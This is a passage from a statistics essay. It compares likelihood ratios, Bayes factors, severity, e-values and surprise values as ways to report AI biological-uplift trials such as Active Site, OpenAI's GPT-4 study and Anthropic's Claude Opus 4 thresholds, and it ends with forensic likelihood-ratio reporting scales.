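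The method also doesn't penalize vague claims, so "AI has some effect, good or bad" can never lose to "AI has no effect".

### Averaging over the range

A Bayes factor penalizes vagueness by averaging the likelihood over the whole range, so effects that fit badly count against the claim. Suppose "AI helps" means that the odds ratio is 1.5, 2 or 3, each with a weight of one-third. The result for Active Site's core tasks had a probability of 0.170, 0.105 or 0.041 under these effects, using the conditional likelihood. The average is 0.105, compared with 0.251 for no effect, so the Bayes factor is 2.4 in favour of no effect. (This matches the ratio for a doubling of the odds only by coincidence.)

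Other weights give other answers from the same nine successes.

| Weights for "AI helps" | Bayes factor, no effect over "AI helps" |
|---|---|
| All on an odds ratio of 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% on 1.5, 10% on 2, 10% on 3 | 1.7 |
| One-third each on 1.5, 2 and 3 | 2.4 |
| 10% on 1.5, 10% on 2, 80% on 3 | 4.2 |
| All on an odds ratio of 3 | 6.1 |
| Even over all odds ratios from 1 to 3 | 2.1 |
| Even over all odds ratios from 1 to 10 | 7.7 |
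| Even over all odds ratios from 1 to 100 | 84 |

With only the three moderate effects, the choice of weights matters fairly little, because any choice gives a Bayes factor between 1.5 and 6.1. The width of the range matters far more. Equal weights on all odds ratios from 1 to 100 put 91% of the weight above 10, although they may seem to express ignorance about the size of the effect. If AI had multiplied the odds of success by 10, eight or nine of the nine successes would probably have been in the AI arm. Only four were, so the evidence against this version of "AI helps" is 84 to 1, well past Royall's benchmark of 32 for strong evidence. A company that wanted to report strong evidence against uplift could get it by defining uplift so broadly that most of the effects it covered were implausibly large.

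Even "equal weights" is ambiguous. Giving the range from 1 to 2 as much weight as the range from 2 to 4 is a natural choice for a ratio, and it reduces the Bayes factor for odds ratios between 1 and 10 from 7.7 to 3.4.

Averaging can also conflict with the axiom about broader claims. In cell culture, the data favour a doubling of the odds over no effect by 4.2 to 1. But if "AI helps" spreads its weight evenly over odds ratios from 1 to 10, the Bayes factor is about 1.3 in favour of no effect. A Bayesian could reasonably reply that this version of "AI helps" mostly predicts effects much larger than a doubling, and that this should count against it. But a headline saying that the data favoured "no effect" over "AI helps" would mislead readers who didn't know the weights.

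The best protection is to fix the weights before the trial and base them on something other than the researchers' preferences, such as a forecasting survey like Active Site's. A report could then give the Bayes factor for those weights, along with the results for a set that gives more weight to small effects and a set that gives more weight to large ones.

### What the 85.5% means

Hong and colleagues averaged over a range of effects in their pooled model of all five tasks, but they reported a posterior probability rather than a Bayes factor. The model gave an 85.5% chance that AI helps with a typical task.

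The 85.5% is the probability of a hypothesis given the data, so unlike a likelihood ratio, it also depends on the prior. It equals odds of 5.9 to 1. If the prior gave help and hindrance equal chances, the Bayes factor is also 5.9, and a sceptic who started with a 20% probability that AI helped would end up at about 60%. If the prior already favoured help, the data contributed less. Hong and colleagues describe their priors as "weakly informative", but that description alone doesn't tell readers how much prior probability help and hindrance each had.

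The remaining 14.5% is the probability that AI makes people worse at the task. It does not include the chance that AI does nothing, because a model of this kind spreads probability over a continuous range, where an effect of exactly zero has zero probability. The 85.5% includes improvements far too small to matter. It therefore measures how likely AI is to help rather than hinder, not how likely it is to help rather than make no difference, and still less how likely it is to help enough to worry about.

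For the three core tasks, the same model gives a 77.8% probability that AI helps. The nine successes alone would give only about 35%, using a very flat prior that treats help and hindrance alike. The difference comes from pooling the tasks. Both percentages are legitimate, but a reader who saw only the 77.8% would not guess that the result on the primary endpoint was slightly against AI helping.

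### Publishing the whole curve

Researchers could also leave the weights to their readers, as the AI safety researcher Nate Soares proposed in his essay *Report likelihoods, not p-values*. A trial report would publish the likelihood of every effect size, as a curve or a table, without singling out two hypotheses.

The following table does this for two of Active Site's outcomes, with each likelihood divided by the likelihood of no effect. (The core tasks use the conditional likelihood and cell culture the profile likelihood.)

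| Odds ratio | Core tasks | Cell culture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.003 |
| 1 (no effect) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

To compare any two effects, a reader divides one row by the other. Both outcomes were "not significant", but these comparisons show how they differ. In cell culture, the data favour a doubling of the odds over a tripling by 3 to 1, and over a fivefold increase by about 80 to 1. It is also very improbable, given these data, that AI halved the odds. For the core tasks, halving the odds fits the data almost as well as no effect, but a fivefold increase fits badly.

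A reader who prefers Bayes factors can calculate one from the same table. The average of the core-task figures for 1.5, 2 and 3 is 0.42, and 1 divided by 0.42 gives the earlier figure of 2.4. The curve also avoids the problem with multiplying best-fitting effects. If two teams test the same model on the same task, a reader can multiply their curves row by row, so that each row assumes the same effect in both trials. For the invented trials with 8 and 2 successes, the combined curve peaks at 25%, the overall success rate across both trials.

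Publishing the curve takes researchers almost no effort, and they should do it whatever else they report. But an official can't determine from the curve alone whether AI helps, because she still has to decide which effects matter. Two officials could choose different rows in the cell culture column, and a company could quote whichever row suited it.

### Anthropic's thresholds for Claude Opus 4

If a policy already specifies which effects matter, researchers can compare those. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial with two such thresholds. Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk at acceptable levels, while an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk.

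Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group averaged 25% ± 13%, the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reported uplifts of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Every participant made at least one critical error.

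Anthropic published no likelihood ratio for the two thresholds, but the averages are enough for a rough one. Let *T* and *C* be the average scores with and without AI, *s_T* and *s_C* their standard errors, which measure how far luck would typically shift each average, and *r* the uplift in question. If the true uplift is *r*, then *T* − *rC* should be close to zero. The misfit is

(*T* − *rC*)² ÷ (*s_T*² + *r*² × *s_C*²),

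and the likelihood ratio for two values of *r* is *e* raised to half the difference between their misfits. (This is a profile likelihood, which assumes that errors in the averages follow a normal curve. With so few people, that is only an approximation.)

If the ± figures are standard errors, the misfit for Opus 4 is 0.03 at an uplift of 2.8 and 0.87 at an uplift of 5, so the data favour 2.8 over 5 by *e*^0.42, or only 1.5 to 1. But a ± can also mean a 95% confidence interval or the standard deviation of individual scores. Neither the card's account of the trial nor its chart caption defines the ±, and the result depends heavily on which meaning is correct.

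| Meaning of ± | Standard error of the averages | Opus 4: ratio for 2.8 over 5 | Opus 4: 1/8 interval for the uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 13 points | 1.5 | 1.0 upwards, with no upper limit |
| 95% confidence interval | 6.6 points | 5.0 | 1.5 to 5.6 |
| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 4.3 points | 44 | 1.8 to 4.0 |

So the same published scores could be almost useless for choosing between the two thresholds, or strong evidence for the acceptable one.

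The first row is hard to believe. With nine people per group, a standard error of 13 points implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of 39 points. If scores run from 0% to 100% and average 25%, that is possible only if nearly everyone scored close to 0% or 100%, which would be odd for a rubric that awards partial credit.

Choosing between the other two is harder because the card doesn't say what the trial's ± means. Elsewhere, the card gives the rate at which Opus 4 responded harmlessly to harmful requests as 98.43% ± 0.30%. That ± can't be a standard deviation, which would be about 12 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome with that average. This is some reason to think the trial's ± isn't one either, but different teams may have used different conventions. If the trial's ± is a 95% interval, the ratio is 5, or about 9 if the interval was calculated with the wider multiplier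 that suits small groups. If it is a standard deviation, the ratio is 29 with eight people per group and 67 with ten.

Anthropic described the trial again four months later, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The article says that people with Claude 4 models received "much higher scores" and made substantially fewer critical errors, but its text doesn't give the scores or explain the error bars. Anthropic is more careful about an earlier pilot in a real laboratory, in which eight people did basic tasks with or without Claude. It saw no evidence of uplift, but noted that everyone had done surprisingly well and that the pilot was not strong evidence either way.

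The upper threshold has a separate problem. As Ho and Berg noticed, five times the internet group's 25% average is 125%. A fivefold uplift is possible only if that group's true average is 20% or lower and its observed 25% was partly luck. On these data, the fivefold hypothesis fits best with true averages of about 13% without AI and 65% with it. The ratio of 5 or 44 therefore mostly measures how surprising it would be for the internet group to have scored 12 points too high. With the internet group at 25% and the same ± figures, the Opus 4 group would have had to average more than 90% for the data to favour a fivefold uplift over a 2.8-fold one.

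Anthropic may have anticipated this, because the card gives "raw uplift ≥ 0.8" as an alternative to the fivefold threshold. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it is also impossible from a base of 25%. If it means an average score of 80% with AI, it is attainable. The data then favour an uplift of 2.8 over an average score of 80% by 25 to 1 if the ± is a 95% interval, or by about 1,900 to 1 if it is a standard deviation.

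Comparing two thresholds also leaves out the effects between them. Anthropic attached no level of risk to an uplift of 3.5 times, for instance, and a ratio for 2.8 over 5 can't show whether the true figure is 2.5 or 3.5. The 1/8 intervals in the table are more useful. On every reading they extend well above 2.8, so the trial did not show that the uplift from Opus 4 was acceptable, even though the data favour 2.8 over 5. This supports Anthropic's conclusion that the result was too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

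Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4, by contrast, did not meet the threshold for those safeguards. If the ± is a 95% interval, the likelihood ratio for an uplift of 2.8 over one of 5 is 7.4 for Sonnet 4 and 5.0 for Opus 4, which barely distinguishes the two models. Sonnet 4's 1/8 interval for the uplift then runs from 1.0 to 3.8, so the trial didn't rule out an uplift above 2.8 for that model either. If the ± is a standard deviation, the interval runs from 1.2 to 2.7, and the trial did rule out an uplift above 2.8. Anthropic had other tests, but whether this trial supported its decision on Sonnet 4 depends on the meaning of the ±, which its account of the trial didn't define.

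## Objections to the law and the measures its critics prefer

Critics of the law of likelihood think it gives researchers far too much freedom to choose which hypotheses to compare, because someone can always find a hypothesis that fits the data. They also object that the likelihood ratio does not depend on how many tests the researchers ran or why they stopped recruiting, and that it can be large even when neither hypothesis fits the data well. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed other measures, most of which readers can calculate from the published counts.

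### Hypotheses made to fit the data

On each of the five tasks in OpenAI's study, more experts with GPT-4 than without it reached the threshold score. The probability of this result would be 1/32 if GPT-4 made no difference and each task were like a fair coin flip, and 1 if the group with GPT-4 were certain to lead every time. Under the law of likelihood, this result therefore supports "always ahead" over "no effect" by 32 to 1, Royall's benchmark for strong evidence.

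Like Marcus's five coins, this calculation treats the five results as independent, although the same 50 people did all five tasks. If the gaps between the groups on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.5 (in a normal model), the GPT-4 group would lead on all five with a probability of 1/6 even if GPT-4 were useless, and the ratio would be 6. If the result on one task determined which group led on the others, the ratio would be 2.

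The critics' objection would remain even if the tasks were independent. Suppose the group with GPT-4 had led on the first, third and fourth tasks and trailed on the other two. Someone could then propose that GPT-4 always helps with exactly those three tasks and always hinders on the others. The results would also favor this odd hypothesis over "no effect" by 32 to 1. Each of the 32 possible patterns has a hypothesis that makes it certain, so even an AI with no effect would always produce "strong evidence" that it had one. Barnard made the general point that there is always a rival hypothesis on which "things just had to turn out the way they actually did".

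Royall accepted this consequence, as he did with the trick deck of cards. In his view, the data favour the odd pattern over no effect by 32 to 1, and we hesitate only because the pattern was so implausible beforehand. Someone who gave it a probability of 1 in 1,000 before the study should now give it about 3%. "Always ahead" does better because people had a reason to expect it. A person who had been equally ready to believe in any of the 32 patterns would learn nothing about whether GPT-4 has an effect, because the probability of the observed result, averaged over all the patterns, is 1/32, the same as under "no effect".

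The philosopher Deborah Mayo, a persistent critic of the law, thinks that prior plausibility isn't enough to guard against hypotheses found by searching the data. In *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, she argues that a believable hypothesis can still owe its good fit to such a search. Suppose one team names a hypothesis in advance, and another finds the same hypothesis after trying many others. The prior probability and the likelihood ratio may be the same for both, but Mayo thinks the first team has better evidence. She adds that relying on prior beliefs leaves researchers to police themselves, when they are the people most likely to favour their own theories.

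The Active Site trial shows how someone might find a believable story this way. Hong and colleagues report that participants with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The odds ratios for reasoning were almost identical in the two arms, at 1.95 and 1.84, and a direct test for a difference between them gave a p-value of 0.90. But the association was significant in the internet arm (p = 0.020) and not in the AI arm (p = 0.075), so a reader who compared only those two results could conclude, without good evidence, that AI makes up for a lack of natural ability.

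Mayo is right that plausibility is a weak filter, but we can also reject this story using the law of likelihood if we compare the right hypotheses. Hong and colleagues' published test statistic implies that even the best-fitting difference between the arms has a likelihood ratio of only 1.01 to 1 over no difference.

Michael Lew, replying to Mayo's essay, defends the law by adopting Edwards's restriction that it compares hypotheses only within one statistical model. The hypothesis "what happened had to happen" has a separate parameter for every observation, so it belongs to a different model from "AI doubles the odds". The philosopher Greg Gandenberger asked Lew what prevents someone from building a larger model that contains both. Lew answered that every likelihood would then have to come from the larger model, and he doubted that its probabilities could be fully defined. The restriction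 is not very satisfying in principle, but it works well for trial reports, because in a model with one success rate for each arm, an analyst can tailor only the size of the effect to the data.

### How often the evidence misleads

Supporters of the law can also put a limit on how often it will mislead people. Suppose that "no effect" is true and that the researchers named one rival, such as a doubling, before the trial. The probability of a result that favours the rival by *k* to 1 or more is then at most 1/*k*. Each such result is at least *k* times as probable under the rival as under no effect, so the same is true of their total probability, which cannot exceed 1 under the rival.

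This bound holds for any two simple hypotheses and any sample size. A ratio of 8 or more in favour of a false hypothesis occurs at most 12.5% of the time, and a ratio of 32 or more at most about 3% of the time. The actual rates are often lower. In the invented trial of 20 novices, a ratio of at least 8 in favour of a doubling would occur 3.2% of the time if the AI were useless, and a ratio of at least 8 in favour of no effect would occur 1.6% of the time if the AI did double success.

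The proof fails if researchers choose the rival after seeing the data, because it relies on adding up probabilities under a single rival, and choosing afterwards means each result has a different one. In the GPT-4 example, researchers who name one of the 32 patterns in advance would get a misleading ratio of 32 exactly 1 time in 32, while those who choose the pattern afterwards would get one every time.

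The damage depends on how much the researchers can adjust. The following table assumes that AI has no effect on any outcome, that the outcomes are independent, and that the trial is large enough for the usual approximations. After the trial, the researchers fit the best effect size for each outcome, then compare the full set of fitted effects with the hypothesis of no effect.

| Outcomes with an effect fitted afterwards | Chance of a misleading ratio of 8 or more |
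|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 94% |

If researchers choose the best-fitting effect for a single primary endpoint, the chance of strong misleading evidence stays well below the 12.5% limit, but with five outcomes it rises above 50%. The objection about tailored hypotheses is therefore much more serious for studies that measure many outcomes than for those that measure one.

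Mayo (2019) points out in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* that naming several rivals in advance also weakens the guarantee. If researchers name ten rivals and report whichever does best, the chance of a misleading ratio of 32 or more can be as high as 10/32, or 31%.

### Severity

Royall thought that error rates matter when researchers plan a study, but that they don't affect the evidence the data provide once the study is over. Mayo thinks error rates are part of the evidence. She asks how severely the data have tested a claim. A claim passes a severe test if the data fit it, and if the test would probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false.

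Mayo discusses one of Royall's examples, in which an old medical treatment succeeds 20% of the time and a new one succeeds in 9 patients out of 17. The likelihood ratio for a success rate of 80% over one of 20% is 4. Royall would not call the data strong evidence for "more than 20%", because that claim includes a rate of 90%, which fits the data 22 times worse than 20% does. Mayo replies that someone who concludes that the rate is above 20% is not claiming that it is 90%. If the true rate were 20%, the trial would have produced fewer than 9 successes 99.7% of the time, so "more than 20%" has a severity of 0.997. By the same method, "more than 80%" has a severity of only 0.003.

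The two measures are consistent, because a ratio of 4 for 80% over 20% doesn't mean that the rate is likely to be as high as 80%. But a reader who saw only the ratio might easily take 80% to be a good estimate. Severity directly answers questions about a range of effects, without needing weights.

Severity can also be calculated for Hong and colleagues' statement that AI "did not improve completion" of the core tasks. Four of the nine successes were in the AI arm. If AI had raised the odds of success, more than four probably would have been. The statement's severity is the chance of more than four when the odds ratio is exactly 1, the hardest case to tell apart from a small benefit. That chance is 0.51. The trial had only about an even chance of giving a result less favorable to the statement, so it hardly tested the statement, though weaker statements have higher severity.

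| Claim about the core tasks | Severity | Likelihood ratio, no effect over the odds ratio named |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio is below 1 (AI does not help) | 0.51 | 1 |
| Odds ratio is below 1.5 | 0.73 | 1.5 |
| Odds ratio is below 2 | 0.85 | 2.4 |
| Odds ratio is below 3 | 0.95 | 6.1 |
| Odds ratio is below 5 | 0.99 | 29 |

Unlike power, severity is calculated from the observed result. The trial had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, yet "below 2" has a severity of 0.85 because the AI arm did worse than the control arm. In the row for 3, the severity is close to 0.95, because an odds ratio of about 3 is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. A severity table is essentially a set of confidence limits at different levels, each attached to a claim.

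Unlike the likelihood ratio, severity depends on the number of tests. For cell culture considered alone, the claim that AI helps has a severity of 0.94. But cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes, and a reader may have picked it out because it had the smallest p-value. If AI had no effect on any of the four, and they were independent, at least one would have a p-value of 0.059 or less up to 22% of the time. Accounting for this selection lowers the severity to about 0.78. The likelihood ratio for the planned effect is 2.4 in both cases.

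A supporter of the law can reply that results in molecular cloning don't change what happened in cell culture. If 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without it, those counts are equally good evidence about cell culture whether the researchers measured one task or four. This seems right as long as the researchers report all four results, as Hong and colleagues did, so that readers can see the unimpressive ratios as well as the impressive one. Mayo's objection is much harder to answer when a report contains only the best result, because the ratio would mislead readers even though it was accurate.

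Severity alone can't solve the problem of selective reporting. If a company ran 20 tests and published the two most reassuring, nobody outside it could calculate the correct severity without knowing about the other 18. Researchers therefore need to register their outcomes and report all of them, whichever measure they use. An author who knows about the search must adjust the severity to account for it, whereas the likelihood ratio stays the same and readers learn about the search only if the author mentions it.

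### Stopping when the result looks good

Researchers sometimes test the data as they come in and stop when they like the result. Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021), in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, cite a survey in which more than 55% of psychologists admitted to adding data until the results looked good. This practice makes false positives more likely than the p-value suggests. Suppose the researchers in the invented trial calculate a p-value after every novice and stop as soon as it falls to 0.05 or below. If the AI does nothing, they will announce an effect by the twentieth novice 11% of the time, compared with 3.2% if they test only once at the end.

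If a two-sided test is repeated after every observation, the false-alarm rate rises as the trial gets longer. Mayo puts it at 24% after 20 observations, 37.5% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. A researcher who keeps testing for long enough is certain to reach significance, even if there is no effect.

The likelihood ratio does not depend on why the researchers stopped testing. Eight successes among 20 novices favour a doubling of the success rate by 8.1 to 1, whether the researchers had planned to test 20 people or stopped because the ratio had just passed 8. Critics object that this seems to let researchers keep testing until they get the ratio they want.

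When two hypotheses are named in advance, the probability that the likelihood ratio ever reaches *k* in favor of the false one is at most 1/*k*, even if researchers check it after every novice. If they stop when the ratio reaches 8, they will find misleading evidence that a useless AI helps in 6.4% of trials by the twentieth novice. That is twice the rate for a single check, but it can never exceed 12.5%, however many novices they test.

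The statistician Leonard Savage gave this answer at a forum in 1959, when Peter Armitage, an expert on medical trials, pressed him about stopping rules. Mayo calls it a sleight of hand, because Armitage had asked about a case with a range of possible effects and Savage replied with a case that had only two. She has a point, because the guarantee disappears if researchers can choose the effect size after they stop. Someone who waits until a two-sided p-value falls to 0.05 can then report the best-fitting effect, whose likelihood will be about 6.8 times that of no effect. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* derives the same limit for a p-value of 0.05, and under this stopping rule the researcher is certain to reach it eventually.

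### E-values

The two-hypothesis guarantee has a simple explanation in terms of gambling, and statisticians have built a measure of evidence on it. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that AI has no effect. In the invented trial, each success multiplies her money by 2 and each failure multiplies it by 0.75. These are the same factors that make up the likelihood ratio. If the AI does nothing, 20% of novices succeed, and her money changes on average by a factor of

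0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.

The game is fair, so she can't expect to profit from it, whatever rule she uses for leaving the table. Her chance of ever turning $1 into $8 is at most 1 in 8, because otherwise she could make money on average by playing until she had $8. (This is a case of Ville's inequality.) If she ends up with a lot of money, the game's fairness begins to look doubtful.

Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019), in *Safe Testing*, call the final amount an e-value. More exactly, an e-value is the observed value of any nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, credit the statistician Glenn Shafer with interpreting e-values as bets. To limit the false-alarm rate to 5%, researchers reject the null hypothesis only if the e-value reaches 20.

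When the null hypothesis is simple, every likelihood ratio or Bayes factor against it is an e-value. In a real trial nobody knows the unaided success rate, so the null hypothesis covers many possible rates. An e-value must then have an expected value of at most 1 under every one of those rates, and Grünwald and colleagues point out that most Bayes factors fail this requirement.

Turner and colleagues found a way to meet this requirement for two success rates. Suppose the researchers expect a success rate of *a* with AI and *b* without it, and let *m* be the average of the two. They take one participant from each arm. A success in the AI arm multiplies the gambler's money by *a*/*m*, and a failure multiplies it by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *m*). The control arm uses *b* in place of *a*. If AI makes no difference, both participants have the same chance of success, and the average factors for the two arms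 add up to 2. Two positive numbers that add up to 2 have a product of at most 1, so on average the pair can't make the gambler richer. This holds whatever the shared chance of success is, so the method works for tasks that almost nobody can do and for tasks that almost everybody can.

For arms of slightly different sizes, *m* becomes a weighted average. In cell culture, Active Site planned for 58% with AI and 53% without it, and the e-value for those rates is

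(0.58/0.555)^53 × (0.42/0.445)^24 × (0.53/0.555)^42 × (0.47/0.445)^34 ≈ 2.4.

The gambler would have turned $1 into $2.40, far short of the $20 she would need. To the nearest tenth, that multiple equals the likelihood ratio for the planned odds ratio. Cell culture came close to significance with a p-value of 0.059, but the corresponding guarantee from the e-value is only 1/2.4, or 0.42. Grünwald and colleagues warn that an e-value will usually indicate less evidence against the null hypothesis than a p-value from the same data. Part of the gap here comes from the very small effect that Active Site planned for.

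An e-value also depends on the gambler's skill. For the full sequence of core tasks, a bet on Active Site's planned rates of 40.4% and 18.8% would have left her with about 5 cents. She would have lost mainly because those rates were much too high in both arms, so the loss doesn't mean the data favour no effect by 20 to 1. Turner and colleagues let her revise the rates after each group of participants, as long as she uses only earlier results. In a trial that recruited in waves, she would soon have learned that very few participants finish the full sequence.

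E-values are most useful when one trial leads to another. Suppose researchers test novices with one AI model and get an e-value of 3. The result looks interesting, so they test a new group with the next model and get 7. The product is 21, which is enough to reject the hypothesis that neither model helps, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. This holds even though the first result prompted the second trial. Turner and colleagues explain that Fisher's method of combining p-values would not be valid in that situation. The product doesn't show which model helped, but researchers can keep accumulating evidence as AI models change, which they can't easily do in a trial with a fixed plan.

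Multiplying e-values isn't valid when the same people produce several results, but Vovk and Wang show that averaging them is. If each e-value averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so does their mean, however closely the results are related. With the planned rates, Active Site's three core tasks have e-values of 2.4 for cell culture, 0.19 for virus production and almost zero for molecular cloning. Their average is about 0.85, so this bet gives no evidence against the hypothesis that AI helps with none of them. The cloning figure is again near zero mostly because planners expected cloning to be much easier than it was.

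Turner and colleagues also applied their method to SWEPIS, a medical trial that ended early because of harm to patients. The published p-value was calculated as if the trial had followed its original plan, so the exact strength of the evidence for stopping was unknown. They found that an e-value would have justified stopping after the same number of harmful events, and that later researchers could have combined it with results from other trials. A misuse trial might also have to stop early, for instance if participants began to learn something dangerous.

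Researchers are still extending the e-value method. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) draws on work about testing many hypotheses at once and about data that arrive one observation at a time. But for a team running a single trial with a fixed number of participants, e-values add little to what a likelihood ratio for a planned effect already provides.

### When neither hypothesis fits

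A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, and it can be large even when both fit the data badly, as with the ratio of 300 million from Active Site's planned success rates. Royall held that observations have "no valid interpretation as evidence in relation to the single hypothesis", so he could not use the law of likelihood to say that a hypothesis fits badly on its own. Mayo considers this a serious gap, because checking a statistical model means asking whether that one model is adequate.

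A p-value can give such a warning, since it measures how unusual the data would be under one hypothesis. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland recommends converting it to a surprise value, which is

−log₂ *p*.

The unit is the bit, and each bit is as surprising as one more head in a row from a supposedly fair coin. A p-value of 0.05 gives 4.3 bits, slightly more than four heads in a row. "Significant" sounds much less impressive in these terms, because most people who saw a coin land heads four times in a row would be mildly curious, and few would conclude that it was rigged.

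For Active Site's core tasks, the p-value of 0.759 converts to 0.4 bits, so if AI had no effect, the result would be less surprising than getting heads on one toss of a fair coin. The cell culture result is 4.1 bits among all participants and 5.3 bits among those who attended regularly. Only the second is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 1.2 bits, little more than the 1 bit for a single coin toss.

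Surprise values also show the problem with the ratio of 300 million, which is that both hypotheses fit the data poorly. If 18.8% of people with AI could finish the core tasks, a count of four or fewer out of 77 would carry 11 bits of surprise. If 40.4% could, it would carry 39 bits. The ratio measures how much worse the second hypothesis is than the first, but 11 bits is as surprising as 11 heads in a row from a fair coin, which is reason enough to doubt the first hypothesis too. Reporting the surprise value for each hypothesis would have alerted readers to look for a better pair.

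A low surprise value is not evidence that a hypothesis is true, because in a very small trial hardly any result would be surprising under any reasonable hypothesis. The fair way to use surprise values is to calculate them for several effect sizes. On the core tasks, the result has a surprise value of 1.9 bits if AI multiplied the odds of success by 1.5, 2.8 bits if it doubled them and 4.3 bits if it tripled them. These values come from the same probabilities as the severity table, so readers can work out either set of figures from the other.

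A surprise value in bits does not measure the strength of evidence for an alternative. Likelihood ratios can also be expressed in bits, and Royall's benchmark of 8 equals 3 bits. In cell culture, the surprise value for no effect is 4.1 bits, but the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting alternative over no effect is only 4.5, or 2.2 bits. Reading the surprise value as support for any particular alternative would therefore overstate the evidence.

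Greenland also prefers to call a confidence interval a "compatibility interval", because it contains the effects reasonably compatible with the data if the rest of the model is right. An ordinary 95% interval contains every effect under which the data would carry at most 4.3 bits of surprise. Zhang and colleagues reported an interval from 2.63 to 6.87 for the odds ratio on their biology problems. By a normal approximation, their data carry roughly 27 bits of surprise if AI had no effect, 8.5 bits if it doubled the odds and 1.1 bits if it multiplied them by 5. These figures describe the result much better than "significant" does, and they show that a wide range of large effects is compatible with the data.

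Many trials already publish an interval, so this reform would only require a change of wording. A table of likelihoods shows how much better the effects near the middle of the interval fit the data than those near the ends, which the interval alone does not show.

None of these measures can detect every fault in a statistical model. Active Site's two arms worked in separate spaces. If equipment in one space had malfunctioned, the success rates would have differed for reasons unrelated to AI. That difference would have counted as evidence about AI in a likelihood ratio, a severity, an e-value or a surprise value, and only someone who knew the laboratory could have corrected the error.

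### Small, pre-registered trials

The objection about tailored hypotheses is weak against the main result of a trial like Active Site's. Hong and colleagues recorded their primary endpoint and the effect they expected before participants started work. They lowered the passing mark for virus production after the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which arm, so they couldn't have chosen a mark to favour either side. The objection is stronger against results that attracted attention afterwards, such as the AI arm's lead on 21 of 22 steps. It is strongest against OpenAI's study, which had many outcomes and no primary endpoint.

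Strong misleading evidence is also a smaller danger than critics of the law suggest, at least for a primary endpoint. With nine successes across the arms, an AI with no effect would have produced a ratio of 8 or more in favour of a doubling of the odds only 0.2% of the time. An AI that did double the odds would have produced a ratio that high in favour of no effect 0.8% of the time. Far more often, the evidence would have been too weak to reach 8 in either direction. Small trials of very hard tasks usually have this problem, and no choice of measure can change that.

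Early stopping was not an issue in the Active Site trial, which assigned all 153 participants in one batch and ran for a fixed eight weeks. Participants got new AI models during the trial, including GPT-5 two weeks before the end, which changed what the trial measured but not when it stopped. Future trials may well add participants as new models appear. If they do, their researchers should either name one pair of hypotheses and keep to it, or use e-values from the start.

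The most important objection for these trials is that the hypotheses may fit the data badly. Planners have to guess how many novices will succeed at a task that few novices have tried, and both Active Site and its forecasters guessed far too high. A likelihood ratio based on such a guess can be wrong by a factor of millions. Conditioning on the total number of successes removes most of this risk. A surprise value for each hypothesis, which takes one line of arithmetic, would show when some risk remained.

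## How people who are not statisticians read likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists have reported likelihood ratios to courts for decades, and psychologists have tested how ordinary people respond to them. These experiments are the closest thing to a test of reporting likelihood ratios to decision-makers who are not statisticians, though officials who read uplift trials may have more training and more time than jurors.

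### The European guideline

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes set out a standard method in its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015). According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), nearly sixty laboratories are meant to adopt it. The Dutch institute has worked this way since 2010.

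The expert starts with two propositions that cannot both be true, usually the prosecution's account and the defence's. Before examining anything, she estimates how probable each possible finding would be under each account, at least to the nearest power of ten. The likelihood ratio is then the ratio of the two estimates for the finding she actually makes. If nobody can state an alternative, she must say that she is not assessing the strength of the evidence. She may use a significance test to describe her findings, but not to assess their strength.

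An expert should not change the propositions to suit the findings. Suppose a man is accused of kicking in a double-glazed window, and the expert expects to find many fragments from both panes on his clothes if he did it. She finds only two, both matching the same pane. If she then asked only whether those two fragments came from that pane, she might get a large ratio against him, even though the shortage of glass counts in his favour. An uplift team would make the same mistake if it planned to test the whole task but then reported a ratio only for the step that went well.

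A large ratio can support a hypothesis that nobody disputes. Suppose a suspect has the victim's DNA on his hands and says it got there through ordinary social contact. A ratio of a million for "the DNA is the victim's" is not evidence of how it got there, but a jury might take it as overwhelming evidence of an assault. Bloomberg made a similar leap when it reported OpenAI's scores for written answers as a finding about the risk of biological threats.

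Experts may report the ratio as a number, in words, or both. ENFSI gives a scale as an illustration:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for one proposition over the other |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 to 10 | weak |
| 10 to 100 | moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong |
| 10,000 to 1 million | very strong |
| over 1 million | extremely strong |

The expert must calculate the likelihood ratio before choosing the word for it, and even a report in words must indicate the ratio's order of magnitude. SWGDAM, a US working group on DNA analysis, traces such verbal scales to a 1987 suggestion by the forensic scientist Ian Evett.

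These labels require much higher ratios than Royall's do. A ratio of 8, which Royall calls "fairly strong", counts as weak here. Active Site's ratios comparing no effect with a doubling of the odds also count as weak for the core tasks, cell culture and cloning. Forensic scientists can use such demanding labels because a good DNA profile may give a ratio in the millions.

### "Weak support"

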